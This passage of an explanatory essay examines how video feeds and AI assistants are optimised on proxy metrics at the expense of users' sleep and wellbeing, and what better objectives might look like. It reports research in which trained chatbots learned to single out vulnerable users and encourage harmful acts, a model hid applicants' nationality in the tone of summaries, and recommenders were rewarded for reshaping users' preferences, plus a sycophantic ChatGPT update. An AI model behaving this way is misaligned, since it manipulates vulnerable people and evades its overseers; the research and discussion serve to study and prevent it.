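Autoplay raises visits by 2, which looks like a wellbeing gain of 1, but the lost sleep takes away 1.5, leaving a net loss of 0.5. The company would wrongly launch autoplay and reject the bedtime feed. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

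Autoplay affects wellbeing in a way that doesn't depend on visits. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes such effects as common in practice. Permanent changes to a feed are especially likely to have them, because they keep affecting people long after the early measurements end.

A proxy can sometimes account for an omitted attribute without measuring it. If each visit in the historical data had reduced sleep by 0.2 units, the model would have learned that a visit was worth 0.3 overall. Its predictions would then be correct for any new change that reduced sleep at the same rate. Autoplay reduces sleep by 0.75 units per visit, so the model would still predict a gain of 0.6 when the true effect is negative. A proxy with a good record can therefore fail on the first change that affects wellbeing in a new way.

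The historical relationship itself may also be misleading. People with plenty of free time may visit more often and also be happier, which would make visits look more beneficial than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that adding more early measurements helps capture the ways a change might act, but hidden common causes can still make the estimate too high. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on Pandora, a music service, estimates from ordinary usage data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

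### Would longer tests solve the problem?

Short tests miss much of the effect that a change to a social network's ranking has on retention. Participants in the workshop reported by Sigerson and colleagues said that the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows an exponential curve, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

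Effects change sign much less often. Most participants thought reversals were rare and that published accounts exaggerate them because reversals make better stories. Microsoft's researchers found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. However, companies usually stop experiments early when the results are very good or very bad, so the long-running ones are not a fair sample.

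The known reversals are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. Facebook users whose feeds were ranked without some quality terms were more active after a month but less active after two years. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos lowered watch time at first but eventually raised it, by 0.5% according to Goodrow. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, users spent less time on it at first but more than the control group after a year. Bing's researchers deliberately made search results worse, and users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

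These results are good evidence that a company can profit from treating users better if it is willing to wait. But the outcome measured in each case was activity on the platform. Two years of data on *S* would allow a more precise estimate of how autoplay affects visits, but would contain no information about *D*.

### Do people come back to what is good for them?

The best argument for retention as a proxy is that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them, as a Facebook employee said in a training video for the 2018 ranking change. Someone deciding whether to keep using an app over several months has more chances to reflect than someone deciding whether to watch the next clip. Moehring and colleagues therefore list long-term retention among the clearer signals of what users want. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that predicted answers to at least one of their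 item surveys correlated with long-term retention, though predicted answers to other surveys did not.

But people also come back out of habit, as the *Digital Addiction* experiment suggests, or because their friends are there, like the students who would have paid to have everyone leave TikTok. In the two-selves model, an app can get steadily worse for people long before they leave.

Retention is therefore more trustworthy for some kinds of change than for others. If a company improves its search results and people keep returning, they probably like the new results, as Bing's experiment suggests in reverse. Retention is much less informative when a change works by altering how often people open the app or how long they stay. Autoplay and reminder notifications can raise retention without improving anything, and a feed that stops at bedtime may lower it even though the change helps users.

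### Tests before trusting a proxy

The easiest way to test a proxy metric requires no experiment. Before launching a change, a team can write down how it might affect users' sleep, money and relationships, then check whether each effect would change the proxy. Late-night autoplay, for example, might reduce users' sleep, but that wouldn't change the number of visits unless tired users blamed the app and left.

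A proxy that passes should then be checked against long experiments that also measured wellbeing. Changes that moved the proxy should have moved wellbeing in the same direction. A correlation across people is not enough, since those with more free time may score higher on both. The experiments should test the same kinds of changes the company wants to judge, because a proxy that works for notifications can be badly wrong about ranking. They should also include some changes that turned out to be harmful.

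Even a comparison of experiments can mislead, because a group that happens to contain more cheerful heavy users will score higher on both visits and wellbeing, making the proxy look good by chance. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy that splits each experiment's participants at random into two halves, then measures the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. This preserves the true effects, which are the same in both halves, and stops a chance imbalance in one half from affecting both measurements.

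The proxy should also lead to better decisions than a trivial rule would. Amudala built 30 simulated experiments from a short-video app's data, and the best early metrics agreed with the long-term outcome on 97% of launch decisions. But those metrics favoured launching all 30 changes, and the long-term outcome favoured launching 29, so launching every change would have scored just as well. The test therefore provides very little evidence of whether the metrics could detect a harmful change.

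Amudala's check on groups of users is more useful. In 68% of cases in the video data, the best metric moved in one direction for a group of users while the long-term outcome across all users moved in the other. The same happened in 13% of cases in an advertising dataset. In some of these cases the metric may have been right because the group really did respond differently, and the company would want to know either way. For wellbeing, the groups worth checking include people who already sleep badly and people who use the app most at night.

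Finally, a proxy has to stay reliable after staff are given a target for it, and Goodhart's law describes how it can fail to. One participant in the workshop imagined a team that finds a link between activity at seven days and activity at 60 days, then starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity at seven days would rise, but its earlier link to activity at 60 days would no longer hold.

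A company can tell whether a proxy still tracks long-term wellbeing only by continuing to measure wellbeing itself. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to continuously run holdouts lasting at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit them to an independent audit. Those holdouts would also need to include questions about sleep and wellbeing, because a year of activity data can validate only a proxy for activity.

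## Would a system that knows more about a person's life do better?

A recommender that has data from only one app might do better with more information about a person's life. A company could connect its feed to a sleep tracker, or reward the feed for how people are doing months later. It could also replace the feed with a general AI assistant, which people already tell about their sleep and relationships. All three changes could help or cause new kinds of harm, depending mostly on what the company rewards the system for.

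### What a feed could do with a sleep record

Suppose the viewer watching the video feed at 1 a.m. wears a sleep tracker that the app can read. The app then has a record that the viewer slept five hours last night. It could also distinguish this viewer from someone about to start a night shift.

A tired viewer may also be more impulsive. Suppose that, in the two-selves model, a short night raises *p*, the chance that each video draws the viewer into the next one, from 0.5 to 0.75. The other numbers stay as they were at 1 a.m. (*v* = 2, *q* = 0.8 and *W* = 1.5).

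| What the feed shows a tired viewer | *p* | Expected videos | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moreish videos, to protect sleep | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The usual mix, ignoring the sleep record | 0.75 | 8 | −2 |
| The most moreish videos, to lengthen the session | 0.9 | 14 | −11 |

In the two rows with losses, the person opened the app out of habit. With the same sleep record, the feed can do much better or much worse than the usual mix.

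If a system maximises the user's wellbeing and interprets new information correctly, that information can't make the user worse off on average, because the system could always ignore it. But this guarantee applies only to the quantity that the system maximises, so better data could help a feed that maximises watch time to increase watch time without improving the user's wellbeing.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this kind of exploitation in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model to earn good ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rated sound advice higher, but a few, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent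 on the therapist, rated encouragement higher. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from context and encourage them to give in, while giving everyone else sound advice.

Without that context, the strategy would not have raised ratings. Suppose encouragement gains one rating point from a vulnerable user and loses one from anyone else. A chatbot that can't tell them apart would lose an average of 0.96 points per conversation by encouraging everyone. One that can tell them apart would gain an average of 0.02 by encouraging only the vulnerable 2%.

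Williams and colleagues designed the scenarios to reward manipulation, so the results don't show how often it would happen with real users. But it could be hard to detect, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers used another language model to filter bad conversations out of the training data, the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

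### Privacy, and who decides when it is bedtime

A run of broken nights in a person's sleep records might suggest a new baby, depression or a second job. A company that holds such records could lose them in a data breach, use them for advertising or have to hand them over to a court.

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, bars companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. For a video app, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. American federal law is looser, because its main health privacy statute, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and firms that handle data for them, but generally not video apps or consumer sleep trackers.

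With consent required, the feed would also have sleep data only for people who choose to connect a tracker, and few people use the controls that platforms already offer. A less intrusive option is to ask users for their bedtime, which gives the app most of what it needs to stop on time. Alternatively, the phone could read the tracker itself and send the app only a signal to stop.

Even with good data and the viewer's full consent, somebody has to decide how the feed should use the data. A parent feeding a baby at 1 a.m. may be glad of a funny video, and so may someone who is lonely. Different theories of wellbeing would lead to different decisions, and a company that treated health as good for everyone might end the session whatever the viewer wanted. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for AI assistants in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They note that standards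 of wellbeing vary between people and cultures, and say designers must make explicit whose welfare a system serves, over what period and by which values.

A well-intentioned recommender can also hide things that people ought to see. Vendrov and Nixon suggest in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that a recommender could filter out text that predictably makes people angry, but they acknowledge that this might hide justified anger, such as anger about the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

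The charge of paternalism is much weaker when people choose the goal themselves. Vendrov and Nixon propose sending each user a monthly summary of how much time they spent on politics, sport, entertainment and education. The user could then set an ideal split for the recommender to aim for. This respects people's different ideas of a good life, but it works only for those who read the summary. Everyone else gets the defaults the company chose, such as a feed that never stops.

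### When it pays to change the user

Rewarding a recommender for later results seems sensible because lost sleep and neglected friendships can take months to affect someone's life. However, a system rewarded for later satisfaction can succeed by making people easier to please as well as by serving them better. People's interests change over time, as Wang and colleagues point out, and recommendations are one cause of that change.

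Suppose a feed shows one video a night for two nights, and the viewer honestly rates each one out of ten. On the first night, the viewer would give 6 to a documentary and 4 to a celebrity quarrel. If the viewer watches a quarrel that night, they get involved in the story, and the next night they would give 9 to a quarrel and only 3 to a documentary.

| What the feed shows | First night | Second night | Total of the ratings given | Total by original tastes |
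|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two documentaries | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Documentary, then quarrel | 6 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Quarrel, then documentary | 4 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Two quarrels | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

A feed that maximises each night's rating shows two documentaries. One that maximises the two-night total shows two quarrels, which loses two points on the first night but gains three on the second. Nobody programmed it to change the viewer's tastes, but doing so is the best way to raise the total.

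The viewer hasn't necessarily lost anything. If the quarrels were jazz recordings, the same numbers could describe someone who sits through one dull evening and comes to love the music. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more disturbing case. Bob would currently rate exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but he would rate it at +100 once he believed in them. If a system maximises the sum of Bob's ratings over more than two steps, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The paper points out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable, so the numbers alone may not be enough to decide whose judgement should count.

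Replacing watch time with a better goal doesn't remove this incentive. In another of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained to maximise her later satisfaction might learn that it is easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her to eat well. Similarly, a feed rewarded for how satisfied people are with their sleep could increase its reward by persuading them that five hours is enough.

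### Simulations of shifting tastes

Rewarding a recommender only for immediate results doesn't always avoid the problem. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this with a simulated news service in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In the simulation, seeing an article makes users more interested in that topic, and users who like their recommendations visit more often. The recommender can improve its accuracy by getting better at predicting clicks, or by ending up with users whose clicks are easier to predict.

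Krueger and colleagues first trained each recommender separately, using one user's click at a time. They then trained 20 together, and after every ten steps they replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. They still judged the recommenders by accuracy, but a recommender whose users had already become more predictable was more likely to be copied, so selection favoured recommenders that had changed their users. Accuracy rose faster than with separate training, and users' interests shifted faster and further.

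The simulation shows that a new training method can reward a system for changing people even when the metric stays the same. It can't show how real readers behave, because the researchers built the shifting interests into it. Ordinary product testing might have a similar effect. A ranking formula may optimise only for the next click, but a company that keeps whichever formula has the most active users after six months will favour formulas that have changed people in profitable ways.

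Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step so it can't benefit from its own earlier influence. The remedy worked well in two very simple test problems but failed in the news simulation.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared short-sighted and far-sighted recommenders. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that the feed could easily satisfy. The researchers measured engagement, then calculated how much users would have valued the same items with their original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations.

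| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system achieved 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices would have had slightly negative value to users judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted tastes, though less. Adding the penalty reversed the result but reduced the far-sighted system's engagement by 30%, a loss few companies would willingly accept.

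The penalised system's high scores are partly circular, because the researchers trained it on the same measures they used to judge it. They also chose conditions in which a far-sighted system would benefit from changing users' tastes. As they acknowledge, nobody had yet measured how much recommenders change real people's preferences in unwanted ways.

### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to let a system respond to people's tastes without rewarding it for changing them. The designer first identifies the "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to say what is best and easy to do harm by interfering. Training then scores each action as if those parts had developed as they would have by default. In the two-night example, the default could be that tastes stay the same. Two quarrels would then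 score 4 + 4 = 8, and two documentaries would win with 12.

The paper illustrates the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. An agent trained by the new method takes the long path, because it gets no credit for what the push makes possible. If the person falls in by accident, though, that agent uses the short path.

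When Farquhar and colleagues applied the method to Krueger's news simulation, users' interests shifted more slowly and the recommendations remained about as accurate. The interests still shifted, as they did even with random recommendations. The method removes the incentive to change people but doesn't prevent accidental changes, so it is safe only if those are unlikely to do much harm.

A narrow feed rewarded for the minutes people watch tonight can harm sleep by accident in this way. If the company adds sleep data and a longer horizon while still rewarding watch time, the harm could become systematic. In the two-selves example, a tired viewer shown the usual mix watches eight videos instead of six, so keeping people tired would increase the feed's reward. Narrowness offers some protection because a system can't plan for something it has no information about or reward for.

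Another proposal, in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), is to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences. One limit would apply to each step and another to the total shift over a given period. Both would be measured against how the preferences would have developed under a reference policy. These limits would slow down the feed that turns a documentary viewer into a follower of celebrity quarrels. They would also slow down a feed that introduces people to jazz, unless someone decides in advance that this change is good for them.

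### Short-sighted systems with far-sighted people

A system trained only on immediate reward has less reason to change people, but it also has no reason to teach them anything that takes time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to get round this by leaving the long-term planning to people. At each step, the system maximises

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without using the action's actual results.

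In the jazz version of the two-night example, an overseer who thinks jazz is worth getting to know might add 3 points to the first recording, which would then beat a documentary by 7 to 6. The same overseer might add nothing to a celebrity quarrel, which would lose to the documentary by 6 to 4. The system can still follow a long-term plan, but only one that makes sense to a person beforehand.

One of their experiments used invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten applications, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for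 a Welsh one. With the new method, nationality no longer affected the decisions.

But the problem returned when the researchers based approval on loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from the summaries. If the overseers of a video feed likewise approved whatever had raised retention, they could again reward the feed for changing its users.

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems. It prevents a system from learning good strategies that no overseer would have thought of, and it does not stop bad actions that are rewarded immediately, such as flattery. A large platform would also need to approve billions of recommendations, so it would probably have to train another model to predict its overseers' judgments.

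Short horizons can cause harm that longer ones would prevent. A clickbait video might get a rating of 7 tonight but leave the viewer so disillusioned that tomorrow's documentary gets only 3, whereas without the clickbait each night's video would get 6. A feed that maximises tonight's rating would show the clickbait, but one that maximises the total over both nights would avoid it, because the total would be 10 instead of 12. According to Carroll and colleagues (2024), avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

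They also compared eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change, such as satisfying people's original, current or final preferences. Each could either encourage undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. One of the safest allows an action only if the person would prefer it to inaction both before and after any change in their preferences. In Bob's case, no action meets that condition, so the system would do nothing.

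The case for making today's video feeds count more of a session's immediate harms is stronger than the case for rewarding them for distant results. The evidence that feeds rewarded for distant results would manipulate people's tastes comes from simulations. But real people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment chose to limit their use, and a feed could follow such a limit without any incentive to change the person who set it. A more capable system could find more ways to influence people, which would make the protection that a short horizon provides more valuable.

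### Assistants that hear about the bad night

General AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI can find out that someone is tired without a tracker. People may mention that they can't sleep, have argued with their partner and have a meeting at nine. An assistant can respond to all of this at once, and can suggest going to bed. But this information is only an input, as the time of day is for a video feed, and how the assistant uses it depends on what its developers reward.

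Denton and colleagues at Google call the industry's reliance on immediate satisfaction "alignment myopia". Developers commonly train assistants on people's ratings of individual replies, or on their choices between two replies. These judgements contain little information about how months of conversations affect someone's sleep, skills or friendships.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that rewarded this kind of immediate reaction. Users of Meta AI can respond to a message with a heart, which the company calls a "love" reaction. The team trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts, then used its predictions as part of the reward for training the assistant. The prediction model could read up to ten turns of the conversation, which might mention a user's insomnia or divorce, but it used this context only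 to predict hearts.

Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. New users had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week if hearts made up a ten-percentage-point larger share of their first-day feedback measure. The team then tested three versions of the assistant on real users.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
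|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so the 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may be especially likely to discuss their wider lives.

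The assistant said goodbye more often because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user greeted the assistant, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. These goodbyes had nothing to do with the time of day, though a friendly goodbye might be just what someone needs at 1 a.m. Han and colleagues favoured the milder version and suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply is also very helpful. They didn't measure wellbeing, so the experiment can't show whether the relationship support helped anyone's relationship.

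OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the assistant had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had weakened the reward signal that kept flattery in check. Tests with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

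In August 2025, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people left ChatGPT having done what they came to do. But it also said it paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which measures retention. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing is engaging. Both companies are aiming for something better than maximum screen time, but these statements don't show how much weight wellbeing gets in training.

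The evidence on how assistants affect people's lives is mixed. Denton and colleagues cite research showing that AI companions reduced loneliness and that practising a difficult conversation with an assistant made people more confident in the real one. Other research they cite suggests that flattering assistants can make people feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but that it did not improve their wellbeing. Developers therefore can't assume that advice is good just because people follow it.

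Causes are hard to separate in long-term studies of assistants, as in those of feeds. Denton and colleagues add that the results usually arrive after developers have built the model, and rarely influence how they train the next one.

### Asking people what they want

Optimists can point out that an assistant can ask questions instead of inferring everything from ratings. Vendrov and Nixon imagine a recommender that people could tell about long-term goals, such as getting fit, getting into college or spending more time with friends. It would adjust its suggestions slightly, perhaps by showing more instructional videos or mentioning a good event nearby. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method in which a language model asks follow-up questions to distinguish passing curiosity from a lasting preference.

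An assistant could ask the viewer at 1 a.m. whether they want entertainment or help falling asleep. A one-line answer might reveal more about how much the viewer values time away from the app than months of clicks would, and the viewer would know exactly what they had shared. The assistant could also weigh goals from different apps against each other. If the customer with £60 until payday asked about the headphones, it could suggest buying groceries first, which a shop's ranking formula can't do.

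This is a good reason to expect more from assistants than from feeds, provided developers reward assistants for acting on the answers. Vendrov and Nixon warn that a system that can support people's long-term goals could also work its way deep into their lives, and that companies could use the same technology to make more addictive products. The chatbots that singled out vulnerable users show how an assistant could misuse what people tell it.

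People also give different answers at different times. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. If the assistant always obeys the first request, it holds her to a plan she may have good reasons to abandon, but if it always obeys the latest, the plan doesn't help her when she is tempted. The time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment suggest a compromise, because changes to them took effect only the next day. Under the same rule, Alice could cancel her first request at any time, but the assistant wouldn't help her order fast food until the next day.

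## How should an objective be designed when part of what matters is unmeasured?

A video feed can leave viewers time to sleep without measuring their sleep. Sleep, friends and work all take time, and the platform already records how many minutes each video takes. One way to use that record is to recommend a video only if it is worth the time it takes to watch.

### A price on time

The designer chooses a price λ for each minute, in the same points as a video's value, and the feed ranks videos by

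score = value − λ × minutes

The penalty on each minute of viewing represents the value of time spent elsewhere, which the two-selves model counts per video as *W*. Suppose video A is worth 6 points and lasts ten minutes, while video B is worth 4 points and lasts three.

| Price per minute (λ) | Score of A | Score of B | What the feed should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.7 | Show A first |
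| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | Show B first |
| 1.5 | −9.0 | −0.5 | Stop |

A and B swap ranks when λ is about 0.29. When λ is 1.5, the viewer would gain more by doing something else than by watching either video, so the feed should stop. The earlier example used the same kind of penalty when it subtracted 0.8 points for each minute awake.

The formula compares single videos. If a viewer had exactly ten minutes and the feed had plenty of videos like B, three of them would give 12 points, twice as many as A. The value placed on the viewer's time therefore has to reflect the best alternative use of it, including watching other videos.

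Value also has to be measured by something other than watch time. The feed in the earlier example added half a point for each expected minute, so a penalty of half a point per minute would only cancel that bonus. Predicted survey answers would be a better measure, although current predictions are weak. The penalty is also the same for every minute, so a thriller that keeps someone awake gets the same penalty as a documentary of the same length.

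The large ranking experiments described earlier did not test a penalty for time spent, so the evidence for one is indirect. Most people who could set time limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment chose limits that restricted their use, which suggests they thought some of their time would be better spent elsewhere.

### Who would choose the price?

The penalty for each minute of viewing should be higher at 1 a.m. than at 8 p.m., and higher for someone with an early meeting than for someone on holiday. Few people know what a minute of their evening is worth in points, so viewers would struggle to set the penalty with a slider. A company could instead infer it from an easier choice, such as a time limit. If someone sets a limit of 30 minutes, and the videos available after 30 minutes are worth about half a point per minute, the limit implies a penalty of about 0.5 points per minute.

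A company that sells advertising has a reason to set the penalty low. If A and B are the only videos available, a penalty of 0.1 leads to 13 minutes of viewing and a penalty of 1 leads to 3 minutes. If every minute earns the same amount, the higher penalty cuts the company's revenue from that session by 77%. The viewer would have to open the app more than four times as often to make up for it.

Some companies might choose a high penalty on viewing time. Subscribers pay the same whether they watch for three minutes or 13, so a subscription service loses little unless they cancel. An advertising-funded company might choose a high penalty if people who get more out of the app keep using it for years, or if the law requires it. Otherwise the company is likely to choose whatever penalty suits its revenue. That is a good reason to let users set the penalty, or at least to make the company publish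 it.

### Budgets and stopping points

Someone who can't put a number on the value of their time may still know when they want to stop. With A and B on offer, a budget of three minutes has the same result as any value between 0.6 and 1.33, because either way the viewer watches only B.

Budgets and prices lead to different results when the company's estimates are wrong. Suppose the right price is 0.8, so that A isn't worth watching, but the feed overestimates A's value as 9 instead of 6. A's score rises from −2 to 1, and the feed shows it after B. A three-minute budget would have ended the session before A. But a budget also stops people when they find something unusually good.

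The best evidence for budgets is again the *Digital Addiction* experiment, where limits that people couldn't easily override reduced their use. Most of the platforms' own tools are weaker. According to internal data cited by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, TikTok's daily limit reminders reached between 77% and 91% of users in the year to January 2025 because they were on by default, while only 0.7% to 1.8% used its optional sleep reminders. Even reminders that reach people may have no effect. In another internal TikTok study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of videos suggesting a break.

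American teenagers will soon have stronger default limits on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes a combined two-hour daily limit, which teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission, and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. Direct messages are exempt, so teenagers can still reach a friend at night, but they can also stay up chatting. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* notes that the settlement leaves the default ranking largely unchanged. For ranking, Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological feed.

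### Limits that a high score can't override

A weighted term lets a feed trade one thing for another, while a fixed limit does not. Suppose a feed subtracts 2 points from every diet video after the third in a day. A video that would otherwise score 5 still scores 3, which may beat everything else available, so someone who is anxious about food could see dozens. A limit of three a day would prevent this, however high further diet videos scored. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that falls between the two approaches. It aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of reducing the average.

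Weighted terms are better for harms that build up gradually and whose importance a designer can roughly estimate. Limits are safer when mistakes are serious and nobody knows the right weight. However, a platform can only limit things it can count, such as diet videos or minutes of use after midnight, so it can't put a limit on loneliness. Limits are also crude, since a cap of three diet videos a day might block a doctor's warning against crash diets.

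Companies already use fixed limits to protect their own metrics. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. Users aged 13 to 17 at the 90th percentile of use spent about four hours a day on the app, so a 5% reduction would be about 12 minutes. An employee noted that these users also saw advertisements, so reducing their use could reduce revenue. Much of this evidence comes from plaintiffs' lawyers and experts in lawsuits against the companies, which have not yet had a full chance to present their own evidence.

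The same court filings cite a Meta document that allowed ranking changes to worsen safety by 0.24% for teenagers and 0.1% for users in general. If that allowance applied to each change separately, 20 changes could worsen safety for teenagers by about 4.9% without any of them breaking the rule. A limit should therefore apply to the total decline in safety since a fixed date.

### Optimising the measured part less

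A company can also keep a flawed measure but rely on it less, for example by counting at most ten minutes of watch time per video, or by choosing at random among the videos that score well enough. It could also stop rewarding staff for watch time alone.

Whether gentler optimisation helps depends on the errors in the measure. In the earlier example of a weak Goodhart's law, items were on average only half as good as their scores suggested, so choosing a video that scores 6 points above average instead of 10 would be about 2 points worse for the viewer. Gentler optimisation helps when extreme errors are common, or when the highest-scoring videos also take the most from the rest of the viewer's life.

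A chronological feed is an extreme version of this approach because it ignores predicted engagement entirely. Cunningham and colleagues report that in experiments in 2020, nearly chronological feeds reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual ranking had used quality scores as well as engagement predictions, and the new feeds lost much of the benefit of both. A company could avoid some of the rise in untrustworthy sources by giving less weight to engagement predictions while keeping the quality scores.

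### Goals and controls that few people use

Users could tell a platform directly what they want, but very few do. Meta reported that 0.029% of Instagram users used its "Not Interested" feature between November 2023 and April 2024.

Defaults make a large difference. According to an internal Meta document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden, nearly 50 times the share. The other two-thirds or so cared enough about likes to bring them back, or at least didn't mind the effort.

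In TikTok's own research, between 20% and 59% of users wanted more tools for managing their time, but only 37% knew such tools existed. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings. One platform told the workshop run by Cunningham and colleagues that techniques such as prompting people and making controls easier to find could increase use of the controls as much as tenfold.

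Even a small number of responses can improve the feed for everybody else. Facebook trained a model to predict what users would dislike, using data on which posts people dismissed by tapping the cross. When it added these predictions to its ranking, "worth your time" survey scores rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. But people who use such controls aren't typical, and some hide or report posts to stop others from seeing them.

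### What *Better Feeds* recommends

The Knight-Georgetown Institute brought together 16 specialists, including Moehring and Stray, to write *Better Feeds*. *Better Feeds* argues that chronological feeds are not the only alternative to engagement ranking, and that better designs are rare mainly because companies' incentives differ from users' interests. It recommends that platforms publish the data and approximate weights in their ranking formulas, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the teams responsible. Outsiders could then easily see when a company judges a team only on engagement.

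They also want every platform to offer a feed designed for long-term value and make it the default for minors. A platform that doesn't know enough about what is valuable to minors would have to give them an unpersonalised feed. Since personalisation is worth a lot to platforms, this rule would give platforms a reason to find out. Outside the United States, where constitutional protections for companies' speech are less of an obstacle, the group would extend the default to adults.

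Their proposal for year-long holdouts deals with several of the problems described earlier. Each year, a new group of users would keep the current version of the feed for at least 12 months, and the company would compare them with other users on retention, surveys and measures of wellbeing or harm. Changes meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, could go to everyone, so the company wouldn't have to withhold protection as TikTok reportedly did. An auditor would check that the company hadn't let the old version deteriorate, which would make the new one look better than it was.

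Such a holdout could be sensitive enough to be useful. If a platform with a billion users held out 1% of them and 2% of those answered a wellbeing survey, it would have 200,000 responses. Comparing these with 200,000 responses from users on the new version would give the platform an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.009 standard deviations.

Starting again every year can also hide small losses that add up. If each year's changes lowered wellbeing by 0.005 standard deviations, most annual comparisons would miss it, but after 12 years the loss would be 0.06, about what people gained by leaving Facebook in the 2020 experiment. Keeping a small group on the same version for several years would help, and Moehring and colleagues consider this good practice. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and Meta did something similar with users who saw no advertisements. However,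 no holdout within a platform can detect harm that spreads to the control group, such as friends becoming harder to meet in person.

So far, legislators have taken up these proposals more visibly than platforms have. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) would require platforms to offer default feeds that serve users' long-term value and to publish assessments of how changes affect wellbeing. The institute's *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* reports that Minnesota lawmakers introduced versions of the bill in both chambers in 2026, after the full model reached the Illinois Senate and parts of it reached the Alabama House. According to the institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European Commission has also drawn on its ideas in work under the Digital Services Act.

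The closest thing to a test of such a feed is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, also led by Stray. It had no detectable effect on wellbeing, but the rankings it tried were designed mainly to reduce political hostility. Cunningham and colleagues, again including Stray, think the most promising steps in the near term are asking more people about individual items and improving quality scores. Both would give the feed a better measure of what people value in a video, but neither accounts for what else people could have done with the time.

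### Measuring across several apps

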